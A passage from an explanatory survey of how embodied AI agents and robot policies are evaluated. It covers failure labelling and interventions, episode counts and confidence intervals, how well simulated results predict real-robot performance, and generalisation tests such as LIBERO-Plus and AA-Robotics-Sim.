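The labels for why an attempt failed are much less reliable than the labels for where it failed. The coding agents had only the video and logs, not the simulator's state, and a hand that misses a handle looks much the same whether the agent misjudged the handle's position or moved the arm badly. For 47% of the failures, the most specific cause they gave was "Control". The two labellers also differed in how often they gave no cause. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled every attempt by Kimi 3.1 Pro, and 49% of that model's failures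 have no cause, compared with 9% for GLM 5.3 Flash. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against using the causes to compare agents, and base their main findings on stages and visible problems.

Having people independently label a sample of attempts would show how often the coding agents are right. For many stages, a program could do better than people or coding agents, because it can easily check a condition such as "the fridge is open" from the simulator's state. Writing such checks for all 2,411 stages in the exam would be laborious, but testers could start with the stages where most failures occur.

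### Labelling or changing one thing

Labels describe failures after the fact. A tester can instead use *intervention*, which means supplying one part of the task and measuring how the result changes. *EmbodiedLab* did this by having software handle the instruments, and *LADDER* did it by giving a policy the correct plan.

The two methods can give conflicting results. In *Embodied First Exam*, the coding agents attributed only 4% of sensor-only failures to perception. Yet GPT-6 Astra gained 17 points when it was given exact object state, which amounts to solving about a quarter of its failures. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 4% covers all eight agents, but the gap is too large to ignore. A tester who relied on the labels would have concluded that better vision was hardly worth building. The intervention is more trustworthy here because it does not require anyone to infer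 from a video what the agent believed.

Interventions can give misleading results. In the table above, a plain rerun with almost no change let GPT-6 Astra solve 19% of the tests it had failed at precise stages. It solved 36% with resets, so about half of that gain probably came from trying again, which is why a plain rerun is needed for comparison. An agent may need two kinds of help at once, and then supplying only one shows little. Help can also change more than the tester intends. For instance, giving an agent an exact position saves it the time it would have spent measuring, so an agent that was short of time might improve even if its vision was good.

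Cost limits how many interventions a tester can try. At GPT-6 Astra's average of about $27 per attempt, repeating all 456 core tests costs roughly $12,000 per intervention. Labelling is more useful for deciding which interventions to try, because it covers every attempt and can show, for example, that most agents get stuck at the same catch.

### How many episodes are enough

All these comparisons also need enough data. Suppose a policy puts the cube in the bowl in 6 of 10 episodes. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of episodes, could be quite different from 60%. The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range. For an observed rate *p* over *n* independent episodes, it runs between

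[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 successes in 10 this gives about 31% to 83%, as a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows. Even 10 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 72%. With 60 successes in 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a policy with a true success rate of 60% from one with a rate of 70% takes about 356 independent episodes per policy, for a test that detects the difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal. Many published comparisons use far fewer episodes. The survey cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

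Giving both policies the same starting scenes can reduce the number of episodes needed, because the tester can then look only at the scenes where the results differ. At precise stages, 22 failures were solved by either the run with exact state or the run with resets, but not both. The run with resets solved 18 of them. If the two kinds of help were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

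A narrow interval can still mislead, because the formula assumes independent episodes. Fifty episodes of one cube task say a lot about that task and little about grasping in general. Suppose a tester runs *m* episodes on each task and ρ measures how strongly results on the same task resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). A standard approximation for the effective number of independent episodes is

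*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 10 tasks, 50 episodes each and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between episodes of the same task, the 500 episodes provide about as much evidence as 32 independent ones. Running 500 different tasks once each would provide much better evidence about an ability.

*Embodied Playground* shows how similar a model's results on the same task can be under different conditions. If GPT-6 Astra had solved each of the 400 combinations of task and condition independently with a probability of 23%, it would have solved about 64 of the 100 tasks under at least one condition and almost certainly no more than one or two under all four. It actually solved 40 under at least one condition and nine under all four. The model could solve some tasks consistently but not most of them, so the four conditions provide much less information than four independent tests would.

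Dependence can also arise within a single run. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a test of industrial robots, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left, so a dropped part can spoil several jobs in a row. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence among jobs, and warns that the usual statistical corrections are unreliable when there are few runs.

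### What to report

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about a single task, because a success rate near 50% measured over 10 episodes is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Its own evaluation uses 10 episodes per task and reports only aggregate results. *Physical AI* cites work that criticises robotics papers for inadequately reporting trial counts, initial conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of the 113 papers on robot hands state how many trials were used to calculate a success rate.

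For the cube task, a usable report might read: "With the cube and bowl placed at random, 60 of 100 episodes succeeded (95% interval 50% to 69%). Success means that within ten seconds the cube is in the bowl, released and still for one second." A report on a coding agent should also name the harness, the agent's access, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and account for discarded attempts. In their evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, Chen and colleagues excluded 69 attempts because of infrastructure faults and left another 41 unscored because they fell outside the two-attempt limit. Two of those 41 were successes, and counting them would have given the agent extra chances.

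Testers who cannot run hundreds of episodes can use a *sequential test*, which sets rules in advance for stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods while keeping the same control over errors. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures more detailed than pass or fail, which can reduce the number of trials further. The rules must be set in advance because a tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every episode and stops at the first significant result will find differences between identical policies far more than 5% of the time.

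## Whether simulated results predict results on real robots

A tester can measure a policy's success rate in simulation more precisely by running more episodes, but usually wants to know how the policy will perform on a real robot. Testers may claim that a policy will succeed about as often on a real robot as in simulation. A weaker claim is that policies will rank in the same order on real robots as in simulation.

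Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 10% of simulated attempts and in 40%, 35% and 5% of real ones. The simulation ranks the policies correctly, but each simulated rate is twice the real one. These results are good enough for choosing which policy to develop further, but not for deciding whether a robot may handle glassware unattended.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Simulated images look different from photographs. A policy trained on real footage may misread a simulated table because the shadows are wrong, so it can fail in the simulator and still work in the laboratory. A policy can also succeed in the simulator and fail on a real robot, because the simulator leaves out something that would mislead it in the real world. Berman and colleagues had language models steer a real four-legged robot towards a table marked with a large blue X. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table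 reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until the researchers stopped it. A simulated arena without glass could not have revealed this weakness.

Errors in simulating contact are largest for soft objects, liquids and tight fits. They matter only once the robot touches something, so a simulator can accurately predict how well a robot reaches for a plug but give misleading results for inserting it.

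Delay is a less visible problem. Real motors, cameras and networks all take time to respond. If a hand moves at 20 cm per second and the delays add up to 0.1 seconds, the hand is 2 cm away from where the latest image shows it. Delay can also make a well-behaved controller unstable. Suppose the hand closes a gap *x* at a speed proportional to the gap it sees, but sees the gap as it was τ seconds ago:

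d*x*/d*t* = −*K x*(*t* − τ)

Without delay, the gap shrinks smoothly for any positive *K*. With delay, the hand overshoots and swings back once *K*τ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, and the swings grow once *K*τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. With *K* = 5 per second, the hand doesn't overshoot at a delay of 0.05 seconds, but it swings at 0.2 seconds, and the swings grow at 0.4 seconds. In a simulator without delay, this controller would show none of these swings and would get a perfect score.

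In *RoboDojo*, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed that several policies made real arms jitter and oscillate. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. Delay is probably not the only cause of the jitter, because some policies also jittered in simulation.

An agent can partly compensate if it learns how far the arm actually moved. In a run without this feedback on RoboColiseum, a simulated test of language models, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

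Real sensors are also noisy and imperfectly aligned. A camera that points half a degree away from its assumed direction misplaces an object 80 cm away by about 7 mm. That error hardly matters when dropping a cube into a bowl, but it is too large for a fit with 1 mm of clearance. All four language models in RoboColiseum lost points when the testers added image noise and covered parts of the lens, from 0.20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.77 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If these points are on the same 100-point scale as the overall scores, the losses are tiny, but they could still change the order, because Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only 0.29 points overall.

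Camera placement can affect results on real robots more than noise does. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. One of the real tasks was to put a flower into a vase. On a single-armed robot, the wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up on the table. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower.

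Finally, real rooms vary in more ways than simulated ones. In RoboDojo's simulator, the policy Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 21.98 out of 100 in standard scenes, slightly ahead of Spatial Forcing at 21.25. When the testers randomised the lighting, backgrounds, clutter and objects, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell to 1.57 and Spatial Forcing to 6.98. Because the order reversed, at most one version of the test can correctly predict how the two policies would rank in a given real room.

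SIMPLER, a 2024 project by Xuanlin Li and colleagues, reduced two of these differences in simulated copies of scenes where laboratories had already tested real robots. The researchers placed real photographs behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated arm's controller until the arm followed recorded real motions.

### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. One is the Pearson correlation, and the other is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which SIMPLER introduced. Let *x*ᵢ be policy *i*'s simulated success rate and *y*ᵢ its real one, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ* over *N* policies. The Pearson correlation is

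*r* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √( Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² )

The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line does not have to be *y* = *x*, so the three policies whose real rates were half their simulated rates have a correlation of 1.

The rank violation for two policies *i* and *j* is the difference between their real success rates if simulation puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise:

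*V*(*i*, *j*) = |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| if (*x*ᵢ < *x*ⱼ) ≠ (*y*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ), otherwise 0

MMRV takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the policies:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*(*i*, *j*)

Lower is better, and zero means that no pair is in the wrong order. Consider three invented policies:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Worst rank violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 50% | 10 points |
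| B | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0 points |

Simulation wrongly ranks policy A first, even though the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.95. Policy C does so much worse than the others in both settings that it nearly determines the fitted line by itself. The MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 6.7 percentage points, and a developer who chose A based on the simulation would lose 10 percentage points of success rate on real robots.

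Most studies can't test many policies, so the correlations they report are often uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 measured on five policies has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. With ten policies, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.98. These intervals don't include the uncertainty from running only a few real trials of each policy.

Pooling tasks can produce a high correlation between simulated and real results even when simulation ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose policy A beats policy B in simulation by 90% to 80% on an easy task and by 20% to 10% on a hard one, but B beats A by the same scores on real robots. The correlation over the four points is 0.96 because both policies do better on the easy task, in simulation and on real robots. A correlation across policies within one task is much better evidence for choosing a policy.

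### Ten policies in RoboDojo

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all for two-armed robots, and ten policies have results in both parts. In the real tests, each policy had 10 trials per task, or 180 in total, and three people scored each trial without knowing which policy they were watching. The simulated tests usually had 150 trials per task and used only the ARX X5, while the real tests used the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X for six tasks each.

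| Policy | Simulated success | Real successes (of 180) | Real successes on the ARX X5 (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 23 | 8 |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 6 | 1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2% | 7 | 5 |
| StarVLA-α | 3.2% | 3 | 0 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.0% | 8 | 0 |
| π0 | 1.5% | 3 | 0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.3% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 13 | 2 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

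π0.5 is the best of the ten in both settings, and the two weakest policies are the same. In between, the order changes a good deal. InternVLA-A1 is eighth in simulation and second on real robots. Of the 45 possible pairs of policies, 10 are in opposite orders, and InternVLA-A1 is in six of them.

The correlation calculated from the table is 0.63, with a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.90. Without π0.5, it drops to 0.32. The MMRV is 3.2 percentage points, about half the value for the invented policies, but mostly because the real success rates are so low. The ten policies average under 4%, so even a badly wrong ranking can't produce a large violation.

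The tasks explain some of the changes in ranking. Stacking bowls with the Piper, a robot the simulation doesn't include, accounts for 33 of the 67 real successes. Of InternVLA-A1's 13 successes, 11 came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles on the Piper, and all eight of GalaxeaVLA's successes were on the same robot. On the ARX X5 alone, InternVLA-A1 still ranks third, but with only 2 successes in 60 trials. The correlation for the ARX X5 is 0.65, based on 17 successes in 600 trials.

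Chance variation between trials is a less likely explanation for InternVLA-A1's high ranking. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole real test three times with π0.5, InternVLA-A1 and GalaxeaVLA, and the standard deviation of overall success was at most 1.3 percentage points. But the repeats used the same tasks, so they don't reduce the effect of task choice.

The researchers did not design RoboDojo to measure transfer, and its simulated and real tasks are not matched pairs. The policies are also somewhat different, because the researchers trained one set of copies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones. The comparison is therefore between ways of building a policy, averaged over different tasks. It can't show whether simulation predicts how policies rank on any one task, or whether simulated and real success rates match. Expert human operators succeeded 76% of the time in simulation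 and every time on the real robots, so the simulated tasks were harder for people as well.

### Simulators built from scans and video

A simulator that copies the test room removes some of this ambiguity. PolaRiS, released in 2025, turns short video scans of real scenes into simulated ones. Such systems often use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs and can produce almost photographic images of it from new angles. The blobs aren't solid, so the developer has to add collision shapes, masses and friction separately.

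Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to soft objects in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025). They reported correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real performance on packing plush toys, routing a rope and pushing a T-shaped block. The result is encouraging because soft objects are hard to simulate, but it covers only three short tasks.

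These methods mainly address rendering. A scan records what a mug looks like but not its weight or how slippery its handle is. PolaRiS also gives policies some extra training on simulated data to adapt them to the remaining visual differences, so the policy tested in the simulator is not exactly the one that runs on the robot.

Language models may make such copies easier to build. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), 机器之心 described a demonstration in which the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera recordings and motion data from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene, handled the physical parameters and produced a MuJoCo version that could replay the recorded actions. Replaying recorded actions is a weaker test of a simulation than predicting whether a policy will succeed, because a policy that misses an object will make motions that are not in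 the recording.

According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, researchers have shown that a simulator can predict how real robots will perform on short tabletop tasks, a few of them with soft objects, but have not yet shown this for household activities with many steps. In these longer activities, a small error in how a simulated drawer slides can change everything the robot encounters afterwards, so a simulator that predicts single grasps well may not predict the whole activity.

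### Language models on physical robots

Tests of language models on real robots have become common only in the past few months. Most have no simulated counterpart, but they show which kinds of task still succeed on real hardware. In the tests that 机器之心 reported, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the puzzle piece requires precision that agents also lack in simulation.

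*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found the same pattern on a wider range of robots:

| Real task | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding objects with a mobile robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

The paper describes the model's 17 successes in 18 real-robot trials as matching simulation, where it exceeded 95% on several tabletop benchmarks. The match is loose, because the 95% interval for 17 of 18 runs from about 74% to 99%, and the simulated tests gave the model demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model failed all 11 plug trials. This result is clearer despite the small sample, because 11 straight failures would be unlikely if the true success rate were above 26%.

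The largest real test is probably Ember-0, from the robotics company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. These results show that progress between model generations carries over to real robots, but not whether a simulator would have predicted the size of the improvement.

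Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed AA-Robotics v0.1 in October 2026. In this test, language models control physical robot arms in the company's laboratory (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The simulated test that followed in November uses a humanoid robot, so the two tests do not compare the same robot in simulation and in reality.

Berman and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison with their four-legged robot. They rebuilt one simulated task in the real world, where the robot started about 7.6 metres from the table with the blue X, facing away from it. The model had to find the table and walk the robot to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too early, which had also happened in simulation. With older models, the robot drifted off course, and the model's output sometimes described it as getting closer while it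 walked away.

The researchers describe the real runs as generally in line with their simulated findings, but they did too few to calculate reliable success rates. The same kind of mistake appeared in both, much as the real repetitions of *DuoBench* again showed grasping to be the main obstacle. This supports using simulation to find weaknesses, but it doesn't test whether simulation correctly predicts success rates or even their order.

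Some real failures had no obvious simulated equivalent. Claude Opus 4.6, steering with a crosshair drawn on the camera image, judged that a small bin to the left of the crosshair was out of the way. The robot walked into it, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In an informal test, the models had to complete a loop of the office corridors using only the camera. Every model failed, usually because it misjudged where a corridor began or whether it had finished a turn.

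### What this means for coding agents

Most correlation studies compare learned policies, and coding agents may transfer better in some ways and worse in others. A trained policy that meets an unfamiliar surface may repeat the same motion until time runs out, whereas a coding agent can notice that the gripper lands 1 cm too far left and change its program. *Embodied First Exam* tests this ability in its RoboEngineer suite, where the agent has to adapt a controller to hidden dynamics. An agent that does this well in simulation may also be able to correct for a real robot's delays and friction.

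However, coding agents gain more from conditions that only a simulator can provide. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion per attempt, while GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. With ten times as many steps, its success on RoboDojo roughly tripled because it could notice a failed action and try again.

On a real robot, those extra attempts take time and can end in faults or overheating. Two of three plug insertions on one arm ended in a collision fault that the model could not clear. On another robot, the finger motors reached 62 °C during repeated grasps, which interrupted the attempt. On a third, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. On a humanoid robot, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single manipulation attempt took more than an hour.

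Simulated tests can also give agents demonstrations, which real deployments often lack. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a simulated benchmark for humanoid robots, access to demonstrations raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. On a real robot with jointed fingers, the model failed all three grasps without prepared grasping movements and succeeded in all three with human-written ones. A simulated score can therefore differ from a real one partly because the agent received different help, even if the simulated physics is perfect.

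Testers can remove some of these differences inside the simulator. The GPT-6 Astra study used a simulated apartment in which time keeps running while the model thinks. In one episode, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. A simulator that paused during each decision would have made the model's cooking look better.

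Nobody seems to have published a study in which several coding agents attempt the same tasks in simulation and on real robots under the same rules. Testing six agents on ten tasks, with 30 real trials per combination, would take 1,800 real trials, or less than four days at the 480 trials a day that XDOF reports. The testers would have to use the same cameras, retries, demonstrations and clock rules in both settings, and calculate the correlation and the rank violation separately for each task. Until such a study exists, a coding agent's success at moving rigid objects in simulation is reasonable evidence of how it would perform with a real arm, provided that it used only sensors and the clock kept running. Success at inserting a plug in simulation is much weaker evidence, because GPT-6 Astra's real attempts have all failed and nobody has shown that simulators reproduce that kind of contact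 well enough.

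## Whether success carries over to new tasks

Even a simulator that predicted real results perfectly would do so only for the tasks tested. A developer who reads that an agent puts a cube in a bowl 90% of the time usually also wants to know whether it can handle a cup, a cluttered table or a job nobody has tried yet.

Whether success carries over to new tasks is again a question of construct validity, because a claim about general capability covers a range of tasks, and nobody will ever run most of them.

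### From a sample of tasks to a range

Designers choose tasks that their simulator handles well and that a program can score, rather than drawing them at random from the range of tasks. A larger sample of such tasks does not remove the resulting bias. If the tasks were drawn at random, testers could calculate how far the score might be off. For example, if an agent's success rate varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average over 50 random tasks would have a standard error of 30/√50, or about 4 points.

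The inference therefore needs other support. The tasks should be *held out*, meaning that the agent did not meet them in training or practice. Tasks can be held out to different degrees, from a new position of the cube to a new object, a new goal or a whole new kind of job, and success with new positions is little evidence about new jobs. The scenes should also vary in the ways that matter for the claim. Finally, agents that do well on the sampled tasks should also tend to do well on the others. If skill at stacking is unrelated to skill at pouring, a stacking test cannot support a claim about pouring.

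Finally, the tasks should not be solvable by shortcuts. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 90 million parameters and no language encoder, that scored at or near the best reported results on LIBERO. A score at that level is therefore not evidence that a policy understands language.

Lai and colleagues recommend two checks relevant to these conditions. A coverage check determines whether the tasks span the intended abilities or only the cases that were easiest to generate. A leakage check looks for ways the agent could have been exposed to test tasks or scoring rules through training data, public examples or the models that helped build the test. Leakage is especially hard to rule out for coding agents, because their training data may include the test's published code.

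### Practice on random puzzles

One way to keep an agent from memorising its tasks is to generate an enormous number of them, as *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) does with two-dimensional physics puzzles. Levels are built from circles, polygons, joints (some with motors) and thrusters, and the agent controls the motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. These few parts can make a walking problem, a game of pinball or a grasping task.

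A program builds each training level by adding shapes to an empty box. Each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The program then runs the level with the motors and thrusters switched off. If the green shape still reaches the blue one, for instance by falling on it, the program rejects the level as trivial.

Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and there is no quick way to recognise them. The researchers therefore let the agent try a large batch of levels, estimate its success rate *p* on each and calculate the level's *learnability*:

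*p*(1 − *p*)

A level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. It is zero for a level the agent always fails or always solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The agent trains for a while on the levels with the highest learnability, and then the researchers select again. Impossible levels drop out because their *p* is zero. However, a possible level just beyond the agent's current ability also has a *p* of zero, so the method excludes it until the agent happens to solve it.

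The agent trained for 5 billion steps, then attempted levels it had never practised from a set of 74 hand-designed ones. Matthews and colleagues divided random and handmade levels into three sizes. Apart from the floor, ceiling and walls, a small level has up to three shapes, a medium one up to five and a large one up to twelve. The number of pairs of shapes that could collide grows much faster, from 3 to 10 to 66.

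Transfer to the handmade levels weakened as the levels got larger. The agent trained on small levels soon solved most of the small handmade ones. On medium levels it solved fewer, and on large levels its progress was slow and uneven. This may be partly because random levels with more parts are more likely to be impossible, which leaves less to learn from in training. The larger test levels are also harder, so the results don't show how much of the decline comes from a weaker ability to generalise.

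The researchers also placed a machine below a goal it could not reach and checked whether the agent moved it directly underneath. The agent did this very well with a car and less well with a snake. Though less reliable with machines assembled at random from three shapes, it still tended to move them the right way, which an agent that had only memorised levels could not have done.

Practice on random levels also helped the agent learn new ones. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never made the jump. The agent trained on random levels succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen Car-Ramp, and became reliable after a little extra training. But practice on random levels made this kind of difference on only 2 of the 74 levels.

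*Kinetix* is good evidence that an agent can transfer what it learned to new arrangements of familiar parts. It is weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of task, since the parts and the goal stay the same and the random generator could in principle have produced the handmade levels. The agent also received the exact properties of every shape, so it did not need vision.

### When a familiar task changes slightly

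LIBERO's standard test holds out much less from training. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, scenery and success rules as the training tasks, and differ only in starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore do well by learning one motion per task.

Zhou and colleagues altered the scenes and instructions given to three trained policies that had scored above 90%. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction with a tin of soup, a policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still fetched the salad dressing. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. Some changes to positions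 or tasks reduced success from over 90% to zero.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things one at a time, including the camera, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction, to produce 10,030 test tasks. The table shows success rates for three of the ten policies in the paper's first analysis.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Changed camera | Changed starting pose | Reworded instruction | Moved or added objects |
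| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 82% | 77% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 50% | 72% | 34% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 61% | 70% |

These policies are within three points of each other on the standard test, but the first two are 55 points apart when the camera is changed. Some of the camera changes are large, such as moving it up to 75° around the scene, and a laboratory with a fixed camera might never encounter them. The starting pose matters more, because a robot in use begins each job with its arm wherever the previous job left it.

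The good results with reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy that ignores language will also do well when the wording changes. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one LIBERO suite hardly changed. When they changed the instruction and the goal from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to carry out the original task.

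*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) sorts such tests by whether they require a new motion. Rewording an instruction or recolouring an object usually leaves the required motion unchanged, so a policy can succeed by replaying a memorised one. Swapping the objects' positions or changing the task requires a new motion, and only changes of this kind can distinguish a policy that adapts from one that replays. The study also corrected the LIBERO-PRO evaluation, so the exact 2025 figures are somewhat uncertain.

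Several changes at once can be worse than the single changes suggest. Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with no change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one change each, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues define a gap that, after some algebra, has the same sign as

*s*₀₀*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁

If a policy succeeds 100% of the time normally, 80% with image noise and 60% with a new camera angle, multiplying the last two rates predicts 48% success with both changes. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse on pairs of changes than this calculation predicts. A tester who varies one thing at a time will therefore tend to overestimate performance in a room where several things differ at once.

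### What later systems achieve

Fei and colleagues then trained a policy on more than 20,000 recordings with the same kinds of variation. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68% to about 80%. The rate rose from 56% to 93% when the camera changed, but only from 22% to 30% when the starting pose changed. Training on variation can therefore largely fix one weakness while barely improving another, and the 93% applies only to the kind of camera change the policy was trained on.

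Policies without such training have also improved. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that succeeded in 97% of standard LIBERO attempts completed 80% of all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 81% on a sample of 1,506 of those tasks. They also tested two older designs, and the one that scored higher on standard LIBERO was less robust. FastWAM scored 97% on standard LIBERO and 55% on LIBERO-Plus, while ImageWAM scored 93% and 65%.

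Coding agents do better still. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 refined its programs against an adversary, then solved 91% of LIBERO-Plus and 66% of LIBERO-PRO. The best trained policies in the comparison solved 70% and 53%, although they had different training and test conditions.

A program that finds the bowl in the image and computes a grasp does not rely on a memorised position, so it makes sense that moving the bowl does less harm. However, this approach requires practice on each task. *RageVLA* (2026), which presents a trained policy, describes a coding agent called ASPIRE that writes and debugs a separate program for every task on a set of practice layouts. With the two most successful language models, this took about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. In this case, the agent mostly carries over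 its ability to write another program, along with a library of skills saved from earlier tasks.

### Five practice runs and ten new scenes

Coding agents therefore need a test that lets them practice but not reuse their answers. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, released in November 2026, as such a test. A language model attempts ten household and light industrial tasks by controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera.

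For each task, the model first gets five practice episodes, each in a different scene. Afterwards it keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. The test consists of ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Task details also change, such as the melody to play, the chess puzzle to solve or the shelf to use. Each test episode begins in a fresh session with a copy of the same files, so the model cannot learn from one test episode to the next.

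In this design, the model practises every task it is tested on, and only the scenes and details are new. A high score is good evidence that the model can turn brief practice into a method that works in other rooms, but it is not direct evidence about tasks beyond the ten it practised.

Each success counts for 100 points, partial progress earns partial credit, and the final score is the mean over all tasks. These were the top three models:

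| Model | Score | Full successes (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Successes account for 61 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 71 points. The other ten are partial credit from its 39 failed attempts, which earned about 26 points each. Its lead over Fable 5.2 is larger in successes (18) than in points (13.5) because Fable 5.2 earned more partial credit. The gap between the other two models is too small to rank them.

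Success varied widely between tasks, which the mean does not show. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every navigation episode, and most played the whole melody on a toy piano in most episodes. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every episode of setting a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Piano, abacus, cart and navigation accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. The models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

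A score of 71 therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and does not mean that the model can do about 71% of what a household needs. If the designers replaced the piano with a task on which the model scored zero, its score would fall by ten points even though the model had not changed. The mean is even less useful for predicting success on a chore that combines several skills. An agent that always reaches the kitchen but never loads a dish averages 50% on those two skills and never completes the chore. The ten separate task scores are more informative than their mean, although with ten episodes each they are only rough estimates.

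### A whole job in a simulated workplace

Robots' Last Exam tests whole jobs in simulation, such as making a latte or scanning a customer's shopping, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The exam reconstructs workplaces from photographs and videos and simulates their liquids, powders, cloth and machines, so loosely pressed coffee grounds, for instance, affect the brewing that follows.

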